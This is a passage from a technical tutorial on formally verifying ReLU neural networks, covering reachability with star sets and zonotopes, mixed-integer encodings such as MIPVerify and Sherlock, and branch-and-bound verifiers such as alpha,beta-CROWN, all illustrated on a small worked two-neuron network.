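On the worked network, a search that starts at (0.5, 0) finds the right-hand triangle first. To check y ≤ 1.5, it looks for inputs in this triangle with 2·x1 > 1.5. It finds some, which disproves the bound, so it stops without needing to visit the other three triangles. To prove y ≤ 2.5, the search has to visit all four.

The same asymmetry appears in Vincent and Schwager's test of the third ACAS Xu property on four networks. On the two networks that violate the property, RPM finished in 0.01 seconds, while the face-lattice method took more than 5 seconds. On the two that satisfy it, RPM took about twice as long as the face-lattice method. Whether RPM stops early also depends on where its search begins, and four networks are too few to show how often it starts near a violation.

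RPM needs little memory because it can write each finished region to disk and keep only the list of phases. If it runs out of time, the regions it has computed are still exact.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a star set in which each coefficient ranges freely between −1 and 1, so you can compute its range in any direction without a linear program. The upper end is the centre plus the sum of the absolute values of the basis vectors' entries in that direction, and the lower end is the centre minus that sum.

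Zonotopes cannot represent the pieces of an exact cut, because they are always symmetric about their centre. Half of the input square, for example, is a triangle, which is not symmetric. For an unstable neuron with input bounds l and u, a zonotope method instead encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

λz ≤ h ≤ λz − λl, with λ = u/(u − l)

The upper line is the same as the triangle's, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. The parallelogram has twice the area of the triangle. The method represents the gap between the lines with one new coefficient e between −1 and 1.

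Both neurons of the worked network have bounds of −2 and 2, so λ is ½ and

h1 = z1/2 + ½ + e1/2
h2 = z2/2 + ½ + e2/2
y = h1 + h2 = x1 + 1 + e1/2 + e2/2

The zonotope therefore encloses y in [−1, 3]. Its upper bound is tighter than interval arithmetic's 4 because the shared inputs let x2 cancel, but its lower bound is looser than interval arithmetic's 0 and can't be reached, since a sum of two ReLUs is never negative. A tool can compute both enclosures and keep the overlap, [0, 3].

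The loss builds up over many layers. On the third ACAS Xu property, NNV's zonotope mode verified only 2 of the 42 networks that satisfy it, compared with 29 for the approximate star. Tran and colleagues consider zonotopes suitable mainly for very small input sets, such as those in robustness queries.

### nnenum: enumerating paths with several levels of abstraction

Stanley Bak's tool nnenum combines exact splitting on stars with faster enclosures. It follows one path through the network at a time. When a neuron splits the star, nnenum carries one part towards the output and saves the other for later. It can therefore stop at the first counterexample and distribute the saved parts across processor cores.

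Before splitting a case, nnenum tries to settle the whole case with an enclosure, starting with the fastest type and moving to tighter ones only if that fails. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists three types of zonotope and a star with triangle relaxations among these enclosures. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), nnenum later added single upper and lower bounds for each neuron, as in DeepPoly and CROWN. A failed enclosure takes some time, but nnenum stays complete because it can always split again.

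To prove y ≤ 2.5 on the worked network, this strategy first computes the zonotope and triangle bounds. Both are 3, so it splits neuron 1. With neuron 1 inactive, y equals h2, and the zonotope gives h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which proves the property for this case without a linear program or a split of neuron 2. With neuron 1 active, both bounds are still 3, so the strategy must also split neuron 2, and each of the two exact cases gives 2. The search ends after three cases instead of four. In a deep network, an enclosure that succeeds near the input can remove a very large number of later regions.

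### CORA: shrinking the input set

CORA, a toolbox for reachability analysis, also begins with a zonotope, but if the proof fails, it uses the result to discard inputs before splitting anything. It can do this because the output zonotope still contains the coefficients of the input set, so a condition on the output is also a condition on the inputs.

For the query y ≥ 2.5, the zonotope above gives

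x1 + 1 + e1/2 + e2/2 ≥ 2.5

Since e1 and e2 are at most 1, x1 must be at least 0.5. Any counterexample must therefore lie in the right-hand quarter of the square, so CORA can skip the rest.

On this smaller set, z1 and z2 each lie in [−0.5, 2], so λ rises to 0.8 and each neuron satisfies h ≤ 0.8z + 0.4. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. Two passes therefore prove the property without a split, although both neurons are still unstable.

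Shrinking never removes a real counterexample, because the zonotope includes every output the network can produce. But it stalls when the unsafe inputs the zonotope allows are spread over the whole set, and CORA then has to split the problem into smaller ones. For y ≥ 1.5, the first pass gives only x1 ≥ −0.5, which removes a quarter of the square. Further shrinking cannot produce a proof, because real counterexamples exist.

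### Two-level lattice networks

Another way to make geometry manageable is to restrict the networks. Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry (2021), in *Fast BATLLNN*, verify only two-level lattice networks. Each output of such a network has the form

y = maximum over groups j of (minimum over i in group j of ℓi(x))

where every ℓi is an affine function. ReLUs can compute both the maximum and the minimum, so this is a ReLU network, but its weights contain the affine functions directly. In an ordinary deep network, a verifier has to find them region by region.

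The tool checks whether the outputs stay inside a box, and it can treat each output and each limit separately. An output exceeds b exactly when all the functions in at least one group exceed b at the same input. That takes one linear program per group. The worked network can be written in this form, with one function in each of four groups:

y = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1)

The largest values of these functions over the whole square are 0, 2, 2 and 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5 without working out where each function applies.

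Lower limits take more work to check. An output falls below a when every group contains at least one function below a, and there may be very many ways to choose one function from each group. Fast BATLLNN avoids trying them all by dividing the input space along the planes where the functions equal a. Within each region, the same functions stay below a, so it needs to check each region only once. The number of regions grows only polynomially when the number of inputs is fixed, as with the linear regions of a network with one hidden layer.

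A requirement that compares outputs, such as y1 ≥ y2, combines their maxima and minima, so this shortcut does not apply. Ferlez and colleagues show that an earlier algorithm for such requirements has an exponent twice as large. Most ACAS Xu properties compare scores, so they are not box checks.

Ferlez and colleagues report that the tool was 400 to 1,900 times as fast as leading general verifiers on the same lattice networks and properties. The general verifiers did not use the lattice structure, so the result shows the benefit of using it, not whether converting an ordinary network would be worthwhile. Every continuous piecewise linear function has a lattice form, but that form needs at least as many affine functions as the original network has distinct ones. Ferlez and colleagues do not examine the conversion or the possible increase in size. The method is most useful to engineers who can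 choose the architecture before training, for example when designing a controller.

### What the full set is good for

Most verifiers stop at one counterexample, but an exact reachability method can return all of them because each output piece comes with its input region and affine function. In the worked network, the counterexamples to y ≤ 1.5 satisfy x1 > 0.75 in the right-hand triangle, x1 + x2 > 1.5 in the top one and x1 − x2 > 1.5 in the bottom one. Yang and colleagues computed all the unsafe inputs for an ACAS Xu network that violates the second property, and found that they form a union of 104 polytopes. An engineer can use such a set to see how large a fault is and which situations it affects.

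The output set can also be used to check several properties over the same inputs. The first two ACAS Xu properties have the same input box, so Yang and colleagues could reuse the sets from the first property for the second. Over all 45 networks, the first property took about 31,000 seconds and the second took 255 seconds.

Control systems also need the whole set, because the outputs at one moment help determine the inputs at the next. Tran and colleagues analysed a network that controls a car's speed in steps of 0.1 seconds while the car ahead brakes suddenly. The star set uses the same coefficients for the car's state and the network's command, so it preserves the relationship between them from step to step. With a linear model of the cars, the following car could get closer than the safe distance within five seconds if the car ahead started at less than 27 metres per second. When they added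 a small friction term, NNV found a violation at every starting speed tested.

Vincent and Schwager also trace sets backwards, to find all the states from which a system settles at a stable point. The network for ten time steps of a learned oscillator model had 33,946 regions. This model was continuously invertible, so the states leading to a connected target were also connected, and the search could stop at their edge. It visited only 2,735 regions and took 1 minute instead of 16.

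### Where exact sets become too large

An exact method does the same enumeration whether the property is easy or hard. Interval arithmetic is enough to prove y ≤ 100 on the worked network, but exact propagation still computes all four pieces. On a large network, it can compute millions of pieces for a property that a loose bound would have proved. nnenum and CORA avoid much of this work by stopping as soon as an enclosure is tight enough.

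Verification time depends heavily on the size of the input set, because a larger set makes more neurons unstable. In Yang and colleagues' tests, NNV's exact mode finished all 45 networks within five hours each on the third ACAS Xu property, but only 14 on the first, which has a much larger input box.

The number of neurons is a poor guide to how many output sets an exact analysis will produce. Yang and colleagues tested four networks with three inputs, built by unrolling a controller and the system it controls over time. The networks with 1,427 and 2,292 ReLUs each produced 25,312 output sets. The one with 3,057 ReLUs produced 462,833, but the one with 3,822 produced only 236,062. A user therefore cannot easily tell in advance whether the analysis will finish.

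Exact analysis can be slow even when a network has few inputs. Vincent and Schwager analysed a taxiing aircraft that steers by camera, using a single network to represent the camera image, the controller and the aircraft's motion. The network had only two inputs, the distance from the centreline and the heading error. RPM found 93,298 regions and took 44 hours, or about 1.7 seconds per region. When hundreds of inputs can vary independently, as in image classification, there can be far too many regions for any exact method to list.

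## Finding the largest and smallest output: Sherlock and mixed-integer programming

A range verifier can work without a list of regions by finding the two ends of the range directly. For a network with one output y and a polytope of inputs, these are the largest and smallest values of y over the polytope. The smallest value of y is minus the largest value of −y, so a method for maximising can find both.

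A search that climbs from a starting point can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. To prove that no input gives a higher output, several verifiers use mixed-integer programming, which here means linear programming with some 0/1 variables.

### A ReLU with one 0/1 variable

Suppose a neuron's input z has bounds l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. A variable a records its phase, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. Four inequalities then describe the ReLU:

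h ≥ z
h ≥ 0
h ≤ z − l(1 − a)
h ≤ u·a

When a = 1, the inequality containing l becomes h ≤ z. Combined with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. When a = 0, the inequality containing u becomes h ≤ 0. Combined with h ≥ 0, this gives h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. In each case the remaining inequality holds for any z between l and u. Stable neurons don't need this variable, because each one always satisfies the same linear equation, either h = z or h = 0.

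A mixed-integer solver starts by letting every a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. As Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, this gives back the triangle relaxation. To see why, multiply h ≤ z − l(1 − a) by u and h ≤ u·a by −l, which is also positive. Adding the results cancels the terms in a:

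(u − l)h ≤ u(z − l)

This gives the upper side of the triangle, and h ≥ z and h ≥ 0 give its lower sides. Conversely, every point in the triangle satisfies the four inequalities for some a between 0 and 1.

On the worked network, the relaxed program therefore reaches the triangle's bound of 3 at the input (1, 0), where both neurons have a = 0.75. Since a must be 0 or 1, the solver splits on neuron 1. With a1 = 0, the maximum is 2, at the input (1, −1). The network really produces this output, because a2 = 1 there. With a1 = 1, the maximum is still 3, so the solver splits on neuron 2, and both cases give 2. After five linear programs, the solver has shown that the network's maximum output is exactly 2.

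During the search, the solver keeps track of the largest network output found so far and an upper bound that covers every open case. The true maximum lies between the two. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a user can therefore stop the solver early and still have a valid bound.

### Why the bounds decide the running time

Early encodings used one large constant M in place of −l and u:

h ≤ z + M(1 − a)
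h ≤ M·a

M must be at least as large as every −l and every u. On the worked network, M = 0.5 would limit each neuron's output to 0.5, so the largest y would appear to be 1 and the solver would wrongly report y ≤ 1.5 as proved.

An M that is larger than necessary is safe but weakens the relaxation. The two inequalities combine to h ≤ z/2 + M/2, so the first bound on y is 1 + M. This bound is 3 when M = 2 but 1,001 when M = 1,000. With bounds as loose as 1,001, a solver can rule out few cases early. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) therefore uses interval arithmetic to compute a separate, smaller M for each neuron.

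Using l and u separately tightens the relaxation further when they differ in size. For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 9, the true output at z = 0 is 0. The relaxation with separate bounds allows up to 0.9 there, while the one with M = 9 allows up to 4.5.

Tjeng and colleagues built their verifier, MIPVerify, around tight bounds. It starts with interval arithmetic, which is fast, and solves linear programs only for neurons that still appear unstable. It stops tightening a neuron's bounds once they show that the neuron is stable, because tighter bounds would not improve the encoding. It also skips the linear programs for the first layer, where interval arithmetic is already exact if the inputs vary independently.

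They measured the effect of these choices on a digit classifier, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1. The times are averages per image, in seconds:

| Version of MIPVerify | Computing bounds | Solving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 |
| Linear programs without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 |
| Bounds valid for all images, not just nearby ones | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 |
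| One M per neuron instead of l and u | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 |

The version with bounds for all images also took 3,593 seconds to compute them at the start. With one M per neuron, most of the extra time went into computing bounds, presumably because the linear programs for later layers contain the weaker encoding of earlier ones. Solving alone still took over 1,600 times as long. The network's training had made it easy to verify, so the ratios may differ on other networks.

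The total number of neurons is a poor guide to running time. Tjeng and colleagues tested two classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. One averaged 121 unstable neurons and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds.

Verification time depends on more than the number of unstable neurons. A colour-image classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, 1,906 of them unstable, took 15 seconds on average, while a digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds. MIPVerify could use the bounds alone to rule out about seven wrong labels on the larger network but none on the smaller one. It rules out a label this way when the label's highest possible score is below another label's lowest. The larger network also misclassified 73 per cent of the test images before any change, and those images needed no search.

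Small changes to a network can make it easier to verify. In the 500-neuron classifier, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80 per cent of the first layer's weights and 25 per cent of the second layer's to zero, and rescaled the rest. This cut the average time from 312 to 70 seconds, while the error rate on unchanged images rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 per cent.

The choice of solver also affects the time. On the classifier in the table, the commercial solver Gurobi averaged 3.5 seconds per image, and the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK averaged 19 and 36 seconds.

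### Questions for a mixed-integer solver

The same encoding can answer several questions, depending on what the solver optimises.

The verifier NSVerify checks whether a set of constraints has a solution, rather than optimising the output. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) add the input set and the forbidden outputs as constraints, and prove that a solution exists exactly when some permitted input produces a forbidden output. The user receives either a counterexample or a proof that there is none.

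That theorem assumes exact arithmetic. To prevent rounding errors from making the solver miss a real counterexample, Lomuscio and Maganti allow a small error in the encoding of each neuron. The solver minimises the sum of these errors and accepts a solution if the sum is at most 10⁻⁶. The input it returns may not be a true counterexample, but running the network on it shows whether it is.

They tested four properties of a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. Three held, but the last required the network to strongly prefer pushing the cart to the right when the cart was near the left end of its track. The solver took less than a second to find a state in which the network pushed the wrong way.

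MIPVerify can instead find the smallest change to an input that alters its label. It requires the new label as a constraint and minimises a variable ε that is at least as large as the change in every coordinate. On the worked network, a similar query could find how far the input must move from (0, 0) before y reaches 1.5. The answer is 0.75, so y stays below 1.5 in every smaller box around the origin.

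Cheng and colleagues let the original input vary as well, and look for the smallest change that could make any confident classification uncertain. They define confidence by the probabilities that the softmax function computes from a classifier's scores. Softmax uses exponentials, which a linear program cannot express, but one label is at least α times as probable as another exactly when its score is at least ln α higher. That condition is linear, so the encoding can leave softmax out.

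### Sherlock

Sherlock, a tool by Dutta and colleagues, takes a network, a polytope of inputs and a tolerance δ, and returns an interval that contains every output and extends beyond the true range by at most δ at each end. A single mixed-integer program could find each end, but Dutta and colleagues consider this too slow in practice, so they combine a fast local search with a series of yes-or-no queries.

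To find the upper end, Sherlock proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a point inside the input set and run the network on it.
2. Compute the gradient of y there, by multiplying the layers' weight matrices with the rows of inactive neurons set to zero.
3. Write down the inequalities of the linear region that contains the point. Since y is affine in this region, a linear program can find its best point there in one step.
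4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the new point until y stops increasing by a useful amount. Call the value reached v.
5. Ask a mixed-integer solver whether any input gives y ≥ v + δ.
6. If the solver finds one, return to step 2 from that input. If there is none, report v + δ as the upper end.

Suppose the search on the worked network starts at (0.5, 0), where y = 1. Both neurons are active, so the gradient is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0) and the region is the right-hand triangle. The linear program maximises 2·x1 over the triangle and reaches y = 2, for example at (1, 0). Another step does not increase y.

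With δ = 0.001, the value Dutta and colleagues used, Sherlock now checks whether any input gives y ≥ 2.001. Each setting of a1 and a2 corresponds to one of the four triangles of the input square, and y is at most 2 in all of them. The query is therefore infeasible, and Sherlock reports 2.001 as the upper end. For the lower end, the local search descends to y = 0 and the solver finds no input with y ≤ −0.001, so the reported range is [−0.001, 2.001].

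The queries are necessary because the local search can get stuck from a worse starting point. At (−0.5, 0), both neurons are inactive, so y and its gradient are zero and the local search cannot move. The solver then looks for an input with y ≥ 0.001 and might return (0, 0.5), where neuron 1 is active and y is 0.5. From there, one linear program reaches (1, 1), where y = 2, and the next query ends the search.

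The reported value cannot be below the true maximum, because the last query showed that no input reaches it. It exceeds the maximum by at most δ, because the network does produce v. The procedure terminates because every successful query raises the value by at least δ. With δ = 0.001, raising the value by 1 could in theory take 1,000 rounds, but Sherlock usually needed far fewer. Dutta and colleagues ran it on groups of random networks, and the average number of rounds per group was between 2 and 24, although one network took 407.

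Local search gives the solver a high threshold, which lets it close more cases early. On the worked network, for example, the case with neuron 1 inactive has a relaxed maximum of 2, so a threshold of 2.001 closes it at once, but 0.001 would not. The last query must still rule out every input, so local search does not remove the hardest part of the proof. Dutta and colleagues found that Sherlock solved more instances than Reluplex, but they did not compare it with a single mixed-integer program, so it is unclear how much time the local search saves. Sherlock's queries use the encoding with one large M, and the results from MIPVerify suggest that tighter bounds would speed them up.

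### A range or an answer about one threshold

A range is useful when the limit on the output is not yet known. For a controller with 500 neurons, Sherlock found that the output stays between about −2.69 and 3.00. An engineer can compare this range with the limits of different motors without running the verifier again. On the worked network, the range [−0.001, 2.001] proves y ≤ 2.5, and the input (1, 0) disproves y ≤ 1.5. Only upper limits from 2 up to 2.001 remain undecided.

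A verifier that returns only yes or no can also produce a range, but it needs many queries. If interval arithmetic bounds y within [0, 4], repeatedly halving the interval takes nine queries to locate the maximum to within 0.01.

If only one threshold matters, checking it directly can take much less work than finding the exact maximum. On the worked network, the first linear program gives an upper bound of 3, which is enough to prove y ≤ 3.5, whereas finding the exact maximum took five linear programs.

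Computing a separate range for each output can also lose information about how the outputs are related. Dutta and colleagues proved a digit classifier robust to changes in one corner of an image of a 5 by showing that the score for 5 stayed above 9.62 and no other score exceeded 5.71. If the ranges had overlapped, the network might still have labelled every altered image a 5, because the scores need not reach their extremes at the same input. A verifier avoids this loss by computing the range of the difference between two scores.

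### Mixed-integer solvers in current tools

The leading verifiers no longer rely on a mixed-integer program alone, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). But some tools still use one for networks small enough to solve as a whole, as Marabou 2.0 does in its Gurobi mode.

Mixed-integer programming can also tighten the bounds on individual neurons. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes doing this by replacing the output in the objective with a neuron's input z. Maximising and minimising z gives its bounds, which then improve the encoding of later layers. The program for an early neuron contains only the layers before it, so it is smaller than the program for the whole network. VeriStable tightens the bounds of selected neurons in this way.

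The prototype in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses a mixed-integer solver to reduce the errors that build up in bound propagation. It first runs DeepPoly, which is faster, and then calls Gurobi. One of its test networks had 810 neurons, and each experiment had a two-hour limit.

Shrinking the network first is another way to keep the mixed-integer program manageable. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) replaces the network with one that has fewer neurons and whose weights are intervals instead of single numbers. The smaller network's output range contains the original's, so any bound proved for the smaller network also holds for the original. Using fewer neurons saves time but makes the range wider.

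## Branch and bound with fast bounds: from BaB to α,β-CROWN

A mixed-integer solver splits a problem into cases and bounds each one with a linear program, a method called branch and bound (BaB). Bunel and colleagues argue that Reluplex and Planet are also forms of branch and bound, although both came from research on SAT and SMT solving. Later verifiers kept the scheme but replaced the linear programs with faster bounding methods.

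### Reluplex and Planet as branch and bound

To prove an upper limit on y, branch and bound keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole input set. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an open case.
2. Split it into smaller cases that together cover it.
3. Compute an upper bound on y for each new case, and discard the case if the bound is within the limit.
4. Run the network on one or more inputs from each remaining case, and stop if an output breaks the limit.

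The property holds once the list is empty. The scheme leaves open how to split, how to bound and which case to take next. Bunel and colleagues describe earlier tools by these three choices, and add methods of their own, such as BaBSR:

| Verifier | Splits on | Bounds a case with | Next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | A ReLU that it has repaired too often | Simplex, with a loose relaxation of each ReLU | No priority |
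| Planet | A ReLU, without a heuristic | A linear program with triangles | No priority |
| ReluVal | An input, chosen by gradients | Linear expressions passed forward through the layers | No priority |
| Neurify | A ReLU, chosen by gradients | A linear program | No priority |
| BaBSR | The ReLU with the largest estimated gain | A linear program with triangles | The case with the worst bound |

In this account, Reluplex's relaxation requires only that h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u. On the full input square of the worked network, that gives y ≤ 4, while Planet's triangles give y ≤ 3.

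Conflict analysis is part of what makes these two tools distinctive. Bunel and colleagues mention that both use it, but their algorithm has no step for it. The algorithm removes a case from its list only because of that case's own bound, whereas a clause learned through conflict analysis can rule out cases that the solver has never bounded.

They treat Reluplex's repairs as a heuristic search for a counterexample, which corresponds to step 4. But each repair also starts from the values the previous one left, and the simplex tableau carries over from one case to the next. A scheme that treats every case as a separate problem does not account for the work this saves.

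### The tree for the worked network

To prove y ≤ 2.5 with the triangle relaxation, branch and bound builds this tree:

- Whole square: y ≤ 3, so split neuron 1
  - Neuron 1 inactive: y ≤ 2, proved
  - Neuron 1 active: y ≤ 3, so split neuron 2
    - Neuron 2 inactive: y ≤ 2, proved
    - Neuron 2 active: y ≤ 2, proved

Making neuron 1 active does not lower the bound, because at the input (1, 1) neuron 1 outputs 2 and the triangle relaxation of neuron 2 still allows an output of 1. The tree has five bounds and three final cases.

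A verifier can disprove the false property y ≤ 1.5 at the root if it runs the network on the input that the linear program returns. Planet doesn't do this check, but BaBSR does it for every case.

### CROWN and DeepPoly: substituting back to the input

CROWN computes such bounds without a linear program. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, enclose each neuron between two lines. For an unstable ReLU with bounds l and u on its input, these can be

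αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line passes through the origin and never goes above the ReLU for any slope α from 0 to 1.

To find an upper bound on y, the method starts with y as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs h. It replaces each h with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if its coefficient is negative. This leaves a linear function of the layer's inputs z, which it rewrites in terms of the previous layer's outputs. It repeats these substitutions until only the network's inputs remain. Interval arithmetic then gives the exact maximum of this single linear function over the input box.

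On the worked network, both coefficients in y = h1 + h2 are positive, so the method uses the two upper lines and gets y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, the same bound that the triangle linear program gives.

Computing the lines requires l and u for every hidden neuron. The method finds them by treating each neuron's input z as the output and substituting back from there, one layer at a time. Zhang and colleagues report that the method took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons.

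DeepPoly uses the same kind of backward substitution. Its developers derived it from abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that tracks sets of possible values.

### α: choosing the lower slopes

The slope of the lower line affects a bound wherever the method uses that line. For the lower end of the worked network's range, it replaces both neurons with their lower lines:

y ≥ α1·z1 + α2·z2 = (α1 + α2)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2

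The smallest value of the right-hand side over the square is −2 times the larger slope. Slopes of ½, parallel to the upper lines, give y ≥ −1, the same bound as the zonotope. Slopes of 0 give y ≥ 0, which is exact.

The best slopes are not obvious in a deep network, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, search for them by gradient descent. This method, now called α-CROWN, can stop at any time because every set of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

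When the hidden neurons' bounds l and u are fixed, the best slopes give exactly the triangle linear program's bound. However, α-CROWN can do better than a linear program that starts with the same neuron bounds, because l and u also depend on the slopes in earlier layers, and adjusting those slopes can narrow the triangles in later layers. A linear program cannot treat l and u as variables, because its constraints would no longer be linear. This does not contradict Salman and colleagues' barrier, which compares methods that use the same intervals.

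### β: carrying the split constraints

Splitting a neuron fixes its phase and also restricts the inputs. If neuron 1 is inactive, then h1 = 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Plain bound propagation uses h1 = 0 but ignores x1 + x2 ≤ 0 when it maximises over the whole input box.

In the earlier input set, with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −1 and 1, neuron 2 must be active whenever neuron 1 is inactive. Plain bound propagation does not capture this dependency. It gives only z2 ≥ −0.5, which leaves neuron 2 unstable.

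β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Beta-CROWN*, adds the constraint to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since x1 + x2 cannot be positive in this case, adding β(x1 + x2) can only lower the expression:

z2 ≥ x1 − x2 + β(x1 + x2) = (1 + β)·x1 − (1 − β)·x2

With β = 0, the smallest value over the box is −0.5, as before. With β = 0.5 it is 0.25, which is enough to prove that neuron 2 is active, and with β = 1 it is 1, the exact minimum. Values of β above 1 loosen the bound, but it stays valid.

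For an active neuron, whose constraint is z ≥ 0, the method subtracts βz instead. In a deep network, it adds these terms as the backward substitution reaches each layer. The lower bound on an output f over one case then has the form

f(x) ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of [min over x in X of (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c]

Here a and c are the values bound propagation gives without the split constraints. P and q describe how each multiplier changes the linear function once the substitution reaches the input. When the input region is a box, the inner minimum has a simple formula. Gradient steps improve α and β together. If the hidden neurons' bounds are fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split constraints.

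The multipliers also matter for completeness. On the same smaller box, y is always at least 1, so the property y ≥ 0.9 holds. In the case where both neurons are inactive, though, plain bound propagation computes y = 0. No input belongs to this case, but the verifier cannot rule it out because no neurons remain to split. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with plain propagation is incomplete for this reason. Their tool used linear programs when propagation stopped making progress.

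β-CROWN can detect the empty case itself. Giving both neurons the same multiplier turns the bound into

y ≥ β(x1 + x2) + β(x1 − x2) = 2β·x1 ≥ β

Since β can be arbitrarily large, the bound can grow without limit, which proves that the case is empty. Wang and colleagues show that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete. Their proof relies on optimal multipliers, whereas the program takes only a few gradient steps for each case. Stopping early is always sound, but it can leave open a case that optimal multipliers would have closed.

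### Choosing which neuron to split

BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound. The main part of a neuron's score is the coefficient of its upper line in the bound, multiplied by −ul/(u − l), the height of that line at z = 0. Both neurons of the worked network have l = −2 and u = 2, so each scores 1. A neuron with l = −0.1 and u = 5 and the same coefficient would score about 0.1, because its triangle is nearly flat. The score also accounts for the neuron's bias.

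One backward pass gives the scores of all neurons, which makes the rule fast enough to use at every split. However, the rule ignores how splitting one neuron changes the bounds of others. If two neurons have almost the same weights, fixing one nearly fixes the other, but the score does not include this benefit.

Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) uses BaBSR's scores to select a few candidates. It then computes bounds for the cases that each candidate would create, and splits the candidate that improves the bounds most. β-CROWN can use either rule.

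### Splitting inputs or neurons

ReluVal (2018) splits the input box instead. It passes linear expressions in the inputs forward through the layers and uses gradients to choose which input's range to halve. A smaller box tightens the bounds in every layer, and both boxes produced by a split always contain inputs.

On the worked network, input splitting with CROWN's upper lines also proves y ≤ 2.5. Halving the range of x1 gives y ≤ 4/3 on the left half and y ≤ 8/3 on the right half. Halving the right half again gives 1.8 and 2.4, so the proof takes five bounds, as with neuron splits. If the verifier splits x2 instead, both halves have a bound of 8/3 and need another split, so the proof takes seven bounds.

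Bunel and colleagues' BaBSB quickly estimates the bounds for each possible input split and chooses the input whose worse half has the best bound. Here the inputs tie, because the worse half has a bound of 8/3 either way. A rule based on both halves would select x1.

Input splitting also has trouble with properties that hold with no margin. The limit y ≤ 2 is true, and the neuron tree proves it with the same three final cases. Input splitting with these bounds never proves it, because any box with a corner at (1, 1) contains inputs on both sides of the line z2 = 0. Neuron 2 therefore stays unstable, and its upper line is above zero at that corner. The bound approaches 2 as the box shrinks but never reaches it.

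Whether it is better to split inputs or neurons usually depends on the number of inputs. ACAS Xu networks have five, so a verifier can shrink the input box in every direction with few splits. Halving the range of each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. For images, verifiers therefore usually split neurons, and one such split can separate inputs along a direction that involves many pixels.

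PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, uses both. Its developers report in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that it computes bounds with several kinds of zonotope. It splits inputs on smaller networks, and splits ReLUs and uses a GPU on larger ones. It also accounts for floating-point rounding in its bounds, and its developers describe it as complete for ReLU networks.

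### Many quick bounds against a few tight ones

Bound propagation suits a GPU far better than simplex does, and a GPU can bound hundreds of cases at once. This may outweigh the benefit of solving a linear program for each case, which gives a tighter bound and so closes the case earlier.

Xu and colleagues used batches of 200 to 400 cases. Early in the search, when there are too few open cases to fill a batch, their method can split several neurons of one case at once; splitting eight neurons, for example, gives 256 cases.

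Wang and colleagues compared BaBSR using linear programs with β-CROWN using the same splitting rule on one classifier of small colour images. BaBSR explored about 1,000 branches per instance in an average of 2,368 seconds, while β-CROWN explored about 510,000 in 226 seconds, or roughly 5,000 times as many per second. The BaBSR figures come from earlier published work, so differences in hardware and implementation may explain part of the gap.

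At that ratio, a fast method can split a case about 12 levels deeper than a slow one in the same time, because 2¹² is 4,096. If its looser bounds require 20 more levels, it has to check about a million cases for each one the linear program checks, and the slower linear program finishes first.

The quick bounds are not always looser. On a deeper network in the same experiments, β-CROWN explored about 205 branches per instance, while BaBSR, the linear-programming version, explored about 401. BaBSR's linear programs used rough bounds on the hidden neurons, which α and β can improve.

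### Cutting planes

Some instances need tighter bounds rather than more case splits. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found instances on which leading verifiers ran out of time but a general mixed-integer solver finished fairly quickly, sometimes without branching. They attribute the solver's success to cutting planes, extra inequalities that tighten a relaxation without removing any true solution.

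Their method, GCP-CROWN, accepts cuts of the form

sum over neurons of (r·z + s·h + t·a) ≤ d

where r, s, t and d are constants and a is the neuron's 0/1 phase variable. The neurons can be in any layers. Earlier bound-propagation methods had no phase variables, which many standard cuts need. GCP-CROWN gives each cut a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for each split, so it still needs no LP solver to compute the bound.

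One valid cut for the worked network is h1 + h2 ≤ 2. With a multiplier of 1, it lowers the bound at the root from 3 to 2 and proves y ≤ 2.5 without a split. On real networks, GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a mixed-integer solver with branching switched off. The solver searches for cuts on the CPU while the GPU works through cases. Zhang and colleagues found that a solver can quickly produce useful cuts even for networks it could not verify on its own.

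BICCOS, from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives cuts from cases that the search has already closed. Suppose the verifier has shown that y ≤ 2.5 when both neurons of the worked network are active. Any counterexample must then have at least one inactive neuron, so

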